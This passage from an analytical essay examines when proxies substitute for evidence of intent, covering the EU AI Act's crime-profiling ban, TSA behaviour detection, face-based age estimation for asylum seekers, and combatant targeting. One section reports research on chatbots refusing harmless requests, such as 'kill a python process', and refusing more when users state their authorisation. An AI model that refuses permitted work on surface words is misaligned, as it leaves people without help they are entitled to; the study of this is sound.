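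The evidence must link the claimant's intent to the data and the data to the model's decision, and interpretability can test only the second link. Activation editing does this, but the result would be the same whether the model's "fraud" direction responded to altered receipts, districts or a mixture. A paired-input test can separate the effects of receipts and districts by changing the address and leaving the receipt alone. No test of the model can establish whether altered receipts really come from dishonest people, because that requires evidence about the claimants.

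### Europe's ban on predicting crime from a profile

The European Union's AI Act lets police use accurate evidence of criminal conduct but not substitute a profile for it. Article 5(1)(d), as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, forbids AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #25*, the aim is to judge people on what they actually do.

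On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidance on the Act's prohibitions. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes this guidance as non-binding. The Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat "solely" as a separate condition. Wiggin reports one of their examples, in which a law enforcement agency uses a system that predicts criminal behaviour only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Such a system "may be assumed to be prohibited".

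None of those five facts is a trace of a crime. A man planning a burglary has the same age and car as he would if he were not planning one, so a prediction based on those facts is not sensitive. Thomson's account explains the ban less well. A violent temper might help cause an assault, much as the drunken party might have caused the taxi accident, so on her account it could count as individualized evidence, yet the Act still forbids a prediction based on personality alone. The incentive argument explains this better, because nobody can lower a score based on temperament and address by obeying the law.

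The word "solely" is the weak point. Suppose a police force investigates anyone whose odds of involvement in a burglary exceed 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A man's profile alone puts his odds at 1 to 3. The police then verify that he parked near the burgled shop that evening, which is 1.2 times as likely if he was involved as if he was not. The new odds are

(1/3) × 1.2 = 0.4,

or a probability of about 29%. The system has now used a fact about the crime, so the police could say that the result does not rest solely on profiling. But the man was over the threshold before anyone checked where he had parked. A neighbour who parked beside him, and whose profile gives odds of 1 to 50, ends up at about 2% and hears nothing from the police.

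A literal reading of "solely" would let a police force escape the ban by adding one weak fact to a strong profile. An auditor could apply a stricter test by running the system without the fact. If the man remains over the threshold, the profile alone was enough to flag him. The exception's wording supports this stricter test because it requires the human assessment to be based *already* on facts linked to the crime. On that reading, the police would need grounds to suspect the man before they ran the software, and his having parked nearby would hardly be enough.

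The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban relies on the General Data Protection Regulation's definition of profiling. That definition covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements. A score computed from where someone goes is therefore profiling, just as one computed from nationality is. The ban is thus broader than the example of age and car type suggests, and only the exception separates evidence of a crime from evidence about a kind of person.

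The ban is narrow in other ways. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that it covers assessments of individuals and does not forbid all crime prediction. It generally excludes systems that profile organisations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but it can apply to private companies that act for the police or must assess the risk of crime under laws such as those on money laundering. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after the guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

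### Emotions and sensitive traits

Two other parts of Article 5 cover inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of walking. The first forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use software that infers boredom from the faces of its call-centre staff, even if its inferences are accurate. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring *intentions* from biometric data, but the ban itself mentions only emotions.

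The second forbids systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, so a laboratory can still check whether a face data set includes enough people of each race. The ban on crime prediction lets police reach the same conclusion from better evidence, but these two bans do not follow that pattern. A company that wants to know whether a customer is gay has no legitimate need for better evidence. The inference itself is harmful, and it may do more harm if it is accurate.

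The ban on inferring emotions applies only at work and at school, so it would not protect an airport passenger. The best-documented attempt to infer intent from behaviour took place at airports, where people made the judgments without AI.

### Behaviour detection at American airports

In fiscal year 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began to deploy officers to watch passengers for signs that they might pose a threat, under a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind* reports that officers looked for stress, fear and deception, and that people at the agency believed the way a person swallows, or how wide their eyes are open, could signal a terrorist's intentions.

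The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. In 2010, it found that the TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide without first validating its scientific basis, and cited the National Research Council's view that scientists had not reached a consensus on whether such methods work for counterterrorism. In *Aviation Security* (2013), GAO concluded that the available evidence did not support using the indicators to identify dangerous passengers. The TSA had by then spent about $900 million on the programme, and GAO recommended that it limit further funding. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, disagreed with GAO's analysis of the indicators.

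The department's validation study compared passengers picked by SPOT with passengers picked at random. GAO pointed out that the officers knew which group each passenger was in. An officer who believes in the method may search the SPOT group harder and so find more. The department had also collected data unevenly over the year. Because the number and kind of passengers change with the season, some of the difference between the two groups might reflect when they travelled.

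The TSA later revised its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources to support them. Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program* quotes GAO's account of how it reviewed every source. The travel blog Wandr.me reports in *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS* that GAO rejected 175 of the sources and found too little support for 28 of the indicators.

On Thomson's account, a passenger's trembling is the right kind of evidence because an intention to attack could cause it, just as a taxi's redness causes it to look red. But a fear of flying, a family quarrel or an officer's stare could also make a passenger tremble, and Thomson says that individualized evidence can be weak. A proposed causal link still needs proof that it exists and is strong enough to be useful.

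When an intention is rare, even a much better indicator would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose one passenger in ten million plans an attack, and officers stop 90% of attackers and only 1% of everyone else. For every ten million passengers, they would stop about 100,000 harmless people and, on average, 0.9 attackers. Each passenger stopped would have about a one in 110,000 chance of being an attacker. That might justify a second look at a bag, but not treating anyone as a terrorist.

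### Chatbots and alarming words

Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests can also learn to refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The word "kill" acts as a proxy for intent to harm. Most developers want the chatbot to judge the whole request, so a refusal based on the word alone breaks their own ban on substituting a proxy for intent.

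Such mistakes are common in some models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested how models that take spoken requests respond to harmless questions that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests about defending computer systems. Models refused those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones, and they refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure.

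Honest users often explain themselves, which can make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused more often when users stated that they had authorisation. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found a similar effect among lawyers' requests. They tested four small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. One test asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table shows how often each model refused, with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

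| Model | English, no statement | English, with statement | French, no statement | French, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Anyone can type that they are a lawyer, so by the sensitivity test the claim is poor evidence, and a chatbot has good reason to give it little weight. That would justify ignoring the claim, but Llama 3.1 refused more than three times as often in English when the claim was included. The increase would make sense only if dishonest users made the claim much more often than honest ones, and Kucherenko and colleagues did not test that. The two bottom rows show that a model of this size can handle the same material with almost no refusals.

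### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model might refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or it might represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second happens. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmless requests that the model went on to refuse lay closer to other harmless requests at the first point, but closer to refused requests at the second.

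Zhao and colleagues also edited activations, using a harmfulness direction taken from the first point and a refusal direction taken from the second. They added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

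The second half of that result is ambiguous. "No" is both the correct answer and a typical way to begin a refusal, so pushing a model towards refusal might produce "No" whatever the model represented about harm. A reader raised a related point in the comments on the team's LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the team replied that it had chosen the task so that the two directions would have opposite effects. The experiment still shows that the directions differ.

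Mishra and colleagues tested the separation on 15 models with a method that doesn't depend on such a question. They looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Let π_AB be the probability that model A's internal harm score is higher for a request that A refused and B answered than for one that A answered and B refused. Let π_BA be the same probability with the models swapped. Their statistic is

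Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both scores reflect only the request, they rank the requests in the same order. For example, if π_AB is 0.6, then π_BA is 0.4 and Π is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, both probabilities are high and Π is positive. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, which is about half the value for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. This supports the claim that the two points carry different information, although the test would not detect a tendency to refuse that all the models shared.

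Models differ in what triggers refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo 3's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the wider moral information the model used when asked to judge right and wrong. In Llama 3.1, refusal seemed to respond to broader moral content, but neither this content nor the harm signal is the same as the user's intent.

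Zhao and colleagues propose using the harmfulness signal to catch mistaken refusals. Mishra and colleagues found that the original version of this monitor does badly on requests with misleading wording. Its median AUC for separating harmful from harmless requests was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a simple classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model's activations. Simple probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind reached 0.81, about the same as a classifier that used a numerical summary of each sentence.

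The probes did much better in one test relevant to mistaken refusals. Mishra and colleagues set each probe to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did on harmless requests that sounded violent or criminal. The probes then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the refusals did, while text classifiers trained on the same examples gained only about 3. But at the same setting, one of these probes also flagged 59% of a different group of harmless requests, of which the models had refused only 4%, so installing it would prevent mistaken refusals for some honest users but cause them for others.

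## Estimating age from faces and from account activity

OpenAI gives a more cautious version of ChatGPT to users it estimates are under 18. The UK's Home Office plans to estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces. Age ought to affect the outcome in both cases, so the danger is that an estimate replaces better evidence. How much that matters depends on what happens to people whose age is estimated wrongly.

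### Predicting age from how people use ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model combines a user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics that people discuss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 7 October 2026 that OpenAI had updated its support pages with these details.

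All of these signals are indirect. An account that is active after school and full of homework questions probably belongs to a teenager, but it could belong to a teacher.

If the system estimates that someone is under 18, OpenAI automatically places them in a mode launched in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). This mode reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, risky viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The account stays open and carries no advertisements. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. It can also change later, so an adult may lose some features after months of ordinary use.

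An adult can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. According to the help page, verification is not available to every account, but adults moved into the teen mode by an updated prediction can use it at any time.

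An identity document is a better correction than a selfie because it records the date of birth, whereas the selfie apparently produces another estimate, from the face. A 19-year-old who looks young and asks about homework could get the wrong result from both account activity and the selfie, and would then need the document.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. The help page says that age prediction "is not perfect", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen* quotes an earlier admission that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen mode and saw verification as an invasion of privacy, but such complaints don't show how often errors happen.

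Even a fairly accurate system could misclassify many adults as minors, because most users are probably adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system flags 90% of them and 5% of adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults.

The system can also mistake a teenager for an adult. This error is harder to correct than the reverse, because an adult in the teen mode has an obvious reason to complain and a teenager who prefers the adult version does not. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, parents also cannot verify a teenager's age; only the teenager can.

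OpenAI could measure both kinds of error on accounts whose owners' ages it has confirmed. Many people verify their age because the prediction was wrong, so OpenAI would have to allow for these accounts being unrepresentative. It could also run a paired-input test by copying an account's history, changing only the hours of use, and checking whether the prediction changes. Comparing error rates among confirmed adults would show whether the system mistakes some groups, such as night workers or people writing in a second language, for teenagers more often than others.

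### From a photograph to an age

When someone without documents claims to be a child at the British border and an officer doubts it, the officer has to make an initial decision about their age. In July 2025 the government announced that it would explore facial age estimation to help with these decisions, and it has since dropped its plans to use X-rays and other scans. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) describes testing throughout 2026, with use at the border planned for 2027. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports that Cognitec, a German company, will supply the software under a three-year contract worth £322,000.

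Developers train such software on many photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting the model until its estimates come close to those ages. At the border, the software would estimate a person's age from a new photograph within seconds.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute error*, or MAE. If *a*ᵢ is a person's real age, *â*ᵢ is the estimate and *n* is the number of people, then

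MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|.

Suppose the software estimates the ages of five 16-year-olds as 13, 15, 17, 18 and 22. The errors are 3, 1, 1, 2 and 6 years, which gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.6 years. Estimates of 18, 18, 19, 19 and 19 give the same MAE. But the software estimates that two of the children are 18 or over in the first case and all five in the second. Software with a low MAE can therefore still often mistake children for adults.

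The lowest mean absolute error on visa photographs in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. The Home Office acknowledges that estimates are less precise around ages 16 to 18, where even the top systems have an error of about 2.5 years.

Shops and websites allow for such errors by setting a *challenge age* above the legal limit. A shop that can sell only to over-18s might accept anyone estimated to be 25 or older and ask everyone else for identification.

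Immigration officers already allow a margin, under a rule that gives people the benefit of the doubt. They may immediately treat someone without valid documents as an adult only if two officers independently find that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. If doubt remains, they must treat the person as a child and transfer them to a local authority, where social workers often carry out a much fuller assessment. The Home Office has suggested that the software could use a similar margin, but its guide does not set a challenge age for the border.

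### Lighthouse's audit and NIST's data

In June 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, together with *WIRED* and *The Independent*, published *Asylum by Algorithm*, an audit of the plan. The audit drew on a leaked Home Office report and NIST's data on Cognitec's software.

The leaked report, dated April 2025, covers software from seven companies and 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. About 500 people in the data also had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when disputes over age usually arise. Those photographs were routinely worse than later ones of the same people.

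The report focuses on its best-performing supplier, which may or may not be Cognitec. On average, that supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. For men from Sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was double that of other groups. For girls from the region, it was 4.6 years, so the software could estimate a 14-year-old girl's age as over 18. The average error counts overestimates and underestimates alike, but the report also found that the software tended to overestimate children's ages.

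For the other half of the audit, Lighthouse Reports extracted the data behind the charts on NIST's report card for Cognitec's current version, which Cognitec submitted on 30 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). The software classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as 18 or over in webcam photographs taken by US border officers, and more than a third in better photographs from immigration offices. Across NIST's data sets, it did so for more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa and less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe.

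The border figure means that the typical 16-year-old in those photographs received an estimate at least two years too high. Random errors in both directions could not produce this, because they would leave about half of the estimates below 16. So the software systematically overestimates the ages of 16-year-olds in such photographs.

NIST's earlier results broadly support the audit's findings on image quality and origin. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested Cognitec's previous version in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report NIST has since updated. Among people aged 18 to 24, its MAE was 3.1 years on border photographs and 2.5 on office photographs. With a challenge age of 25 and office photographs, it wrongly accepted about 4% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa and none of those born in Eastern Europe. These results use a different version and threshold, so they cannot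 confirm the two-thirds figure. NIST's data on Cognitec also cannot confirm the 4.6-year figure, which comes only from the Home Office's tests.

The comparison between West Africa and Eastern Europe has limited relevance to the UK. Europeans made up less than 2% of asylum seekers who had age assessments in 2025, while the largest group came from Sub-Saharan Africa. Many people who arrive without documents come from Sudan, Eritrea and Afghanistan. NIST counts Sudan as East Africa and Afghanistan as South Asia, and does not list Eritrea. The Home Office therefore needs results for the nationalities its officers meet.

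Cognitec told Lighthouse that every algorithm in NIST's tests shows demographic bias, and that its own software has low bias compared with software of similar accuracy. Some evidence supports this. Cognitec (2025) announced in August that it had the best average ranking across both sexes and all six regions. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the version Lighthouse audited had a lower error for East African women than its predecessor. But software can lead the rankings and still be too inaccurate for this use.

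### How origin and sex affect an age estimate

An age estimator can make larger errors for one group even if nobody gives it information about origin or sex. Suppose it relies on a single facial measurement *F*, expressed in years, which rises with age. For people from one region, the measurement is two years higher at every age:

*F* = age + 2*G*,

where *G* is 1 for people from that region and 0 for everyone else. If they make up 5% of the training photographs, *F* is on average 0.1 years above the true age. Software that can correct *F* only by subtracting a constant would therefore subtract 0.1. It would then overestimate people from the region by 1.9 years and underestimate everyone else by 0.1. The MAE would be just 0.19 years, so the overall figure would hide the problem.

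The software could remove this error by computing *F* − 2*G*, but it would need to know *G*. A neural network trained on enough photographs from the region may be able to infer origin from the face and learn the correction itself. Finding information about origin in such a network with a probe would not alone reveal a fault, because the network may be using that information to estimate age correctly. Erasing the information could make estimates worse for the people an auditor wanted to protect. A strict ban on the influence of race could therefore conflict with the duty to establish age accurately.

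Real software uses many facial features. Hanaoka and colleagues expect algorithms to respond to skin tone, square jaws, high cheekbones and other traits that vary between groups. They use region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and do not try to measure these traits. Recorded birth dates may also be less reliable in places where many births go unregistered, which could explain some of the measured gap.

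Origin and sex can also interact. The table shows how often Cognitec's previous version estimated from office photographs that a 17-year-old was 25 or older.

| Region of birth | Men aged 17 | Women aged 17 |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 0.6% | 8% |
| East Asia | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Eastern Europe | 0.0% | 0.6% |

If the cells are simply averaged, testing by sex alone would give 3.4% for women, and testing by region alone would give 4.3% for East Africans. Only a test that combines sex and region shows the 8%. NIST puts the uncertainty on that figure at three percentage points, so it is still well above the others.

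Lighthouse found that the effect of sex in the newer version also depended on the photograph. The software mistook 16-year-old boys for adults more often than girls in border photographs, but less often in office photographs. An auditor should therefore compare people of the same known age across combinations of origin and sex, using photographs like the ones officers will take.

A paired-input test is harder to run for origin because the same child can't be photographed once as a West African and once as an Eastern European. Editing the face by computer would require someone to decide which features belong to origin and which to age. Paired tests do work well for checking how estimates vary between photographs of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took on successive days in several years. The estimates should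 have risen by 1/365 of a year each day, but they moved up or down by an average of about one to three years, depending on the algorithm. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

### Raising the challenge age

The Home Office could protect more children by setting the challenge age well above 18. Lighthouse objects that this increases the disparity between groups. A 16-year-old West African is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European of the same age to be classified as an adult at a challenge age of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24.

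A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose estimates for 16-year-olds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, averaging 18.3 in one region and 15.5 in another. At a challenge age of 18, the software would misclassify 54% of the first group and 20% of the second. At 24, it would misclassify 2.9% and 0.2%. The ratio of the two error rates rises from less than three to about twelve, while the gap between them falls from 34 percentage points to less than three. The higher threshold is far better for children in both groups, so the growing ratio is a poor reason to reject it.

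The stronger objection to a higher threshold is that the software would also fail to identify most young adults. NIST's results for Cognitec's previous version, averaged over both sexes and six regions, show how often it estimated that someone was 25 or older:

| Real age | Share estimated at 25 or older |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 17 | 2.7% |
| 18 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 12.5% |

An estimate of 25 or more was therefore nearly five times as likely for a 20-year-old as for a 17-year-old, which makes it useful evidence. An estimate below 25 does little to distinguish the two ages, because the software gave one to 87.5% of 20-year-olds and 97.3% of 17-year-olds. With a cautious threshold, officers would rarely get an answer that helped them make this distinction.

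### The case for helping officers

The government's best argument is that officers already make serious mistakes. From July to December 2025, they initially judged 1,885 people to be adults. Later assessments found that 326 of them (17%) were children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. The share rises to 22% if the 377 cases still undecided are excluded. In all of 2025, officers wrongly judged 755 children to be adults, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*.

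The Home Office points out that officers often work under pressure to process many new arrivals. Software is fast and cheap, requires no intrusive medical examination, and always gives the same answer for the same photograph. Officers are less consistent, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the borders inspectorate found inconsistent decision-making in 2025. The Home Office also argues that an estimate with known limits lets officers check their own judgement, and that better decisions would help keep adults out of places meant for children.

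The officers' 17% and the software's two-thirds measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that officers are more accurate. Among the people officers judged to be adults, 17% were really children, whereas the software put two-thirds of 16-year-olds at 18 or over. To compare officers with the software, we need the share of children whom officers misjudge as adults.

POST's figures allow a rough estimate of how often officers mistake children for adults. In the year to March 2026, officers made about 6,400 initial decisions and judged 43% of the people to be adults. If 17% of those judged adults were children, officers made this mistake in about 7% of all cases. If the other 57% were all children, officers misjudged about 11% of the children they assessed. If only half of that 57% were children, the figure is about 20%.

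By this measure, officers do better than Cognitec's software with border photographs and a challenge age of 18, but worse than its previous version with good photographs and a challenge age of 25. Neither comparison is fair, because officers would use the software only when they already doubted someone's claim to be a child. Children whose claims are doubted probably look older than most people their age, so the software may do worse on them than on the children in NIST's data.

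The software might add little to what officers already know, because exhaustion, trauma and a hard journey can lead both to overestimate a child's age. According to the leaked Home Office report, stress-related ageing appeared to affect the software's accuracy, although the department could not test this systematically. If an officer and the software make the same error because a child looks exhausted, their matching estimates are not two independent pieces of evidence.

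### The cost of an error and the chance to correct it

The same inference carries very different costs in the two settings.

| | ChatGPT | UK border |
|---|---|---|
| An adult comes out as a child | Loses some features until verification | May enter care or a school with children |
| A child comes out as an adult | Misses some protections | May share a room with adult strangers, and face detention or removal |
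| Better evidence | An identity document | Documents, if any exist, or a social workers' assessment |

Most adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can leave it by showing a document, and lose only some time and privacy. When an asylum seeker judged to be an adult is later found to be a child, the correction does not undo the weeks or months spent in adult accommodation. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, has found that children as young as 14 had to share rooms with unrelated adults.

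We can work out how sure an official should be before treating someone as an adult. Let *p* be the probability that the person is an adult, *C* the harm of treating a child as an adult, and *D* the harm of treating an adult as a child. Treating the person as an adult does less expected harm if (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pD*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If treating a child as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a child, an officer should be more than 90% sure that someone is an adult before treating them as one. Officers who followed this rule and judged their own accuracy well would be right about more than 90% of the people they treated as adults. In late 2025, officers were right about at most 83%. Either they were overconfident or they gave less weight to the harm to children.

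For ChatGPT, *D* is small because adults can usually correct the mistake, which supports OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer version when unsure. At the border, *D* is larger because an adult who passes as a child could endanger real children. But officers can also refer the person for a fuller assessment, and the harm of a wrong referral depends largely on where the person lives in the meantime.

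Whether either system breaks a ban on substitution depends on what the estimate is allowed to replace. OpenAI uses its prediction as a provisional answer that an identity document can override. At the border, an officer who treats someone as an adult can deny them the further assessment that might have shown they were a child. Age partly determines how a face looks, so an estimate from a face is better evidence than John's mere presence in the stadium was, but it is much weaker than a full assessment.

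A sensible rule would let officers use the estimate as a reason to refer a case to social workers, but never as a reason not to. Suppose officers had to refer anyone they judged to be an adult but the software estimated to be under 25. At the rates for Cognitec's previous version, 97% of 17-year-olds would be referred. The share would probably be lower among children who look old enough for two officers to mistake them for adults, but the rule would still catch many of the officers' mistakes. It would also refer most 20-year-olds to social workers, which would be expensive.

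The Home Office's plans leave room for the opposite use. The Home Office told Lighthouse that the tool "does not replace or overrule human judgement" and that officers will treat people as children whenever they are uncertain. But an estimate of 22 might make an officer feel certain that someone is an adult. The border security minister, Alex Norris, has promised that people who make false claims will be "identified, detained and removed without delay". Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch warned Lighthouse about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan.

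The Home Office could measure automation bias in a training exercise by giving two groups of officers the same case files and photographs, but telling one group that the software's estimate was 17 and the other that it was 22. The difference in their decisions would show how much the estimate influences them. A trial could then compare officers with and without the software, using later full assessments to check who was right. The trial would have to include full assessments of people whom officers judged to be adults, or it would miss many of the most harmful errors.

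The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its test and trial reports. It also disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told Lighthouse he suspected the government wanted to avoid the committee's criticism. In October 2026, Foxglove was still demanding that the government publish its impact assessments, through a campaign page addressed to the Home Secretary, *Email Shabana Mahmood*.

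## Deciding who is a combatant from patterns of behaviour

Armed forces may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, so they need proper evidence of a person's status, just as border officers need proper evidence of a person's age. Unlike a wrong decision about age, which a later assessment can correct, killing the wrong person is irreversible.

### Status depends on function and conduct

International humanitarian law requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. When someone's status is in doubt, the parties must presume that person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch (2024) objects that software that rates a whole population for suspicion reverses this presumption.

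Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks customary law probably contains the same duty. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage, such as delay. The case for waiting for a slower, more accurate model is therefore much stronger when the faster model makes many mistakes. Suppose the slower model would halve the number of civilians wrongly included among 1,000 proposed targets. It would remove 100 civilians from the list if the faster model had included 200, but only five if it had included 10.

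The law sets no percentage for how sure a commander must be. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, cites two texts from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. Under one, the standard is as much certainty as is reasonably achievable in the circumstances, rather than the strict standard of a criminal trial. Under the other, people planning an attack must seek more information if they have even slight doubt.

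Soldiers in regular armies wear uniforms, but members of many armed groups do not, so officials have to judge membership by what a person does. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists some relevant evidence in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), including doing work for the group similar to a soldier's, giving or carrying out orders within it, and acting in ways that reliably show integration into it. A police officer or clerk who works for the group may do none of these things.

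Sensors provide only indirect evidence of function and conduct. Voss explains that aerial images can't show what is inside a building or why someone is moving, and that video can miss what is just outside the frame. An intercepted call may reveal an intention, but at best it shows what the speaker believes. A drone might film a man loading boxes into a van without showing whether they hold rockets or food, or whether he is acting on anyone's orders.

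### Counting men as combatants

Armies used crude proxies for combatant status long before machine learning. According to The Cipher Brief, "signature strikes" target people based on their patterns of daily activity, and those targeted are typically men of military age. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male". In unsecured areas of Afghanistan, the similar phrase "fighting-age males" covered any male from 15 to 70.

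In 2012, The New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a drone's strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. An anonymous official partly confirmed this to ProPublica. The official said that when the government knew people in a house were building explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed all the military-age men there were involved, because such secretive groups would not let in anyone they didn't trust. Others in the government were unhappy with the method. One official complained to the Times that "they count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are" (quoted in The Intercept, 2014).

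ODNI denied in 2016 that the government deemed all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. It added that its figures for non-combatant deaths included people for whom there was too little evidence either way, which is the opposite of the rule the Times described. But the denial doesn't rule out the narrower practice the anonymous official described, of presuming that every man in a particular house was a fighter. The practice may also have changed between 2012 and 2016.

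ODNI reported 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths from strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2009 to 2015. Estimates by non-governmental organisations ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. ODNI attributed the difference mainly to secret intelligence that outsiders lacked and to misinformation in local media. Outsiders can't test that explanation without seeing the intelligence.

Sex and age are very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. If one person in 1,000 is a fighter, half the population is male and every fighter is male, then learning that someone is male raises the probability that he is a fighter from 0.1% to 0.2%. Being in a house full of explosives is much stronger evidence, but a bomb-maker's brother may live there without being a fighter.

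### Rare fighters and many false alarms

Software can combine far more clues than sex and location, but it still has to find a small number of fighters among many civilians. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 are fighters, and a classifier flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. It would flag 900 fighters and 9,990 civilians, so only about 8% of the people it flags would be fighters.

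If a classifier flags 900 fighters in a population with about a million civilians, it can flag no more than 100 civilians, or about one in 10,000, for 90% of the flagged people to be fighters. "90% accurate" could therefore mean two very different things: that the classifier flags 90% of fighters, or that 90% of the people it flags are fighters.

If half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, checking that each flagged person is male would remove them but leave 900 fighters and 4,995 civilian men. Only about 15% of the people still flagged would be fighters.

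### SKYNET and the couriers' phones

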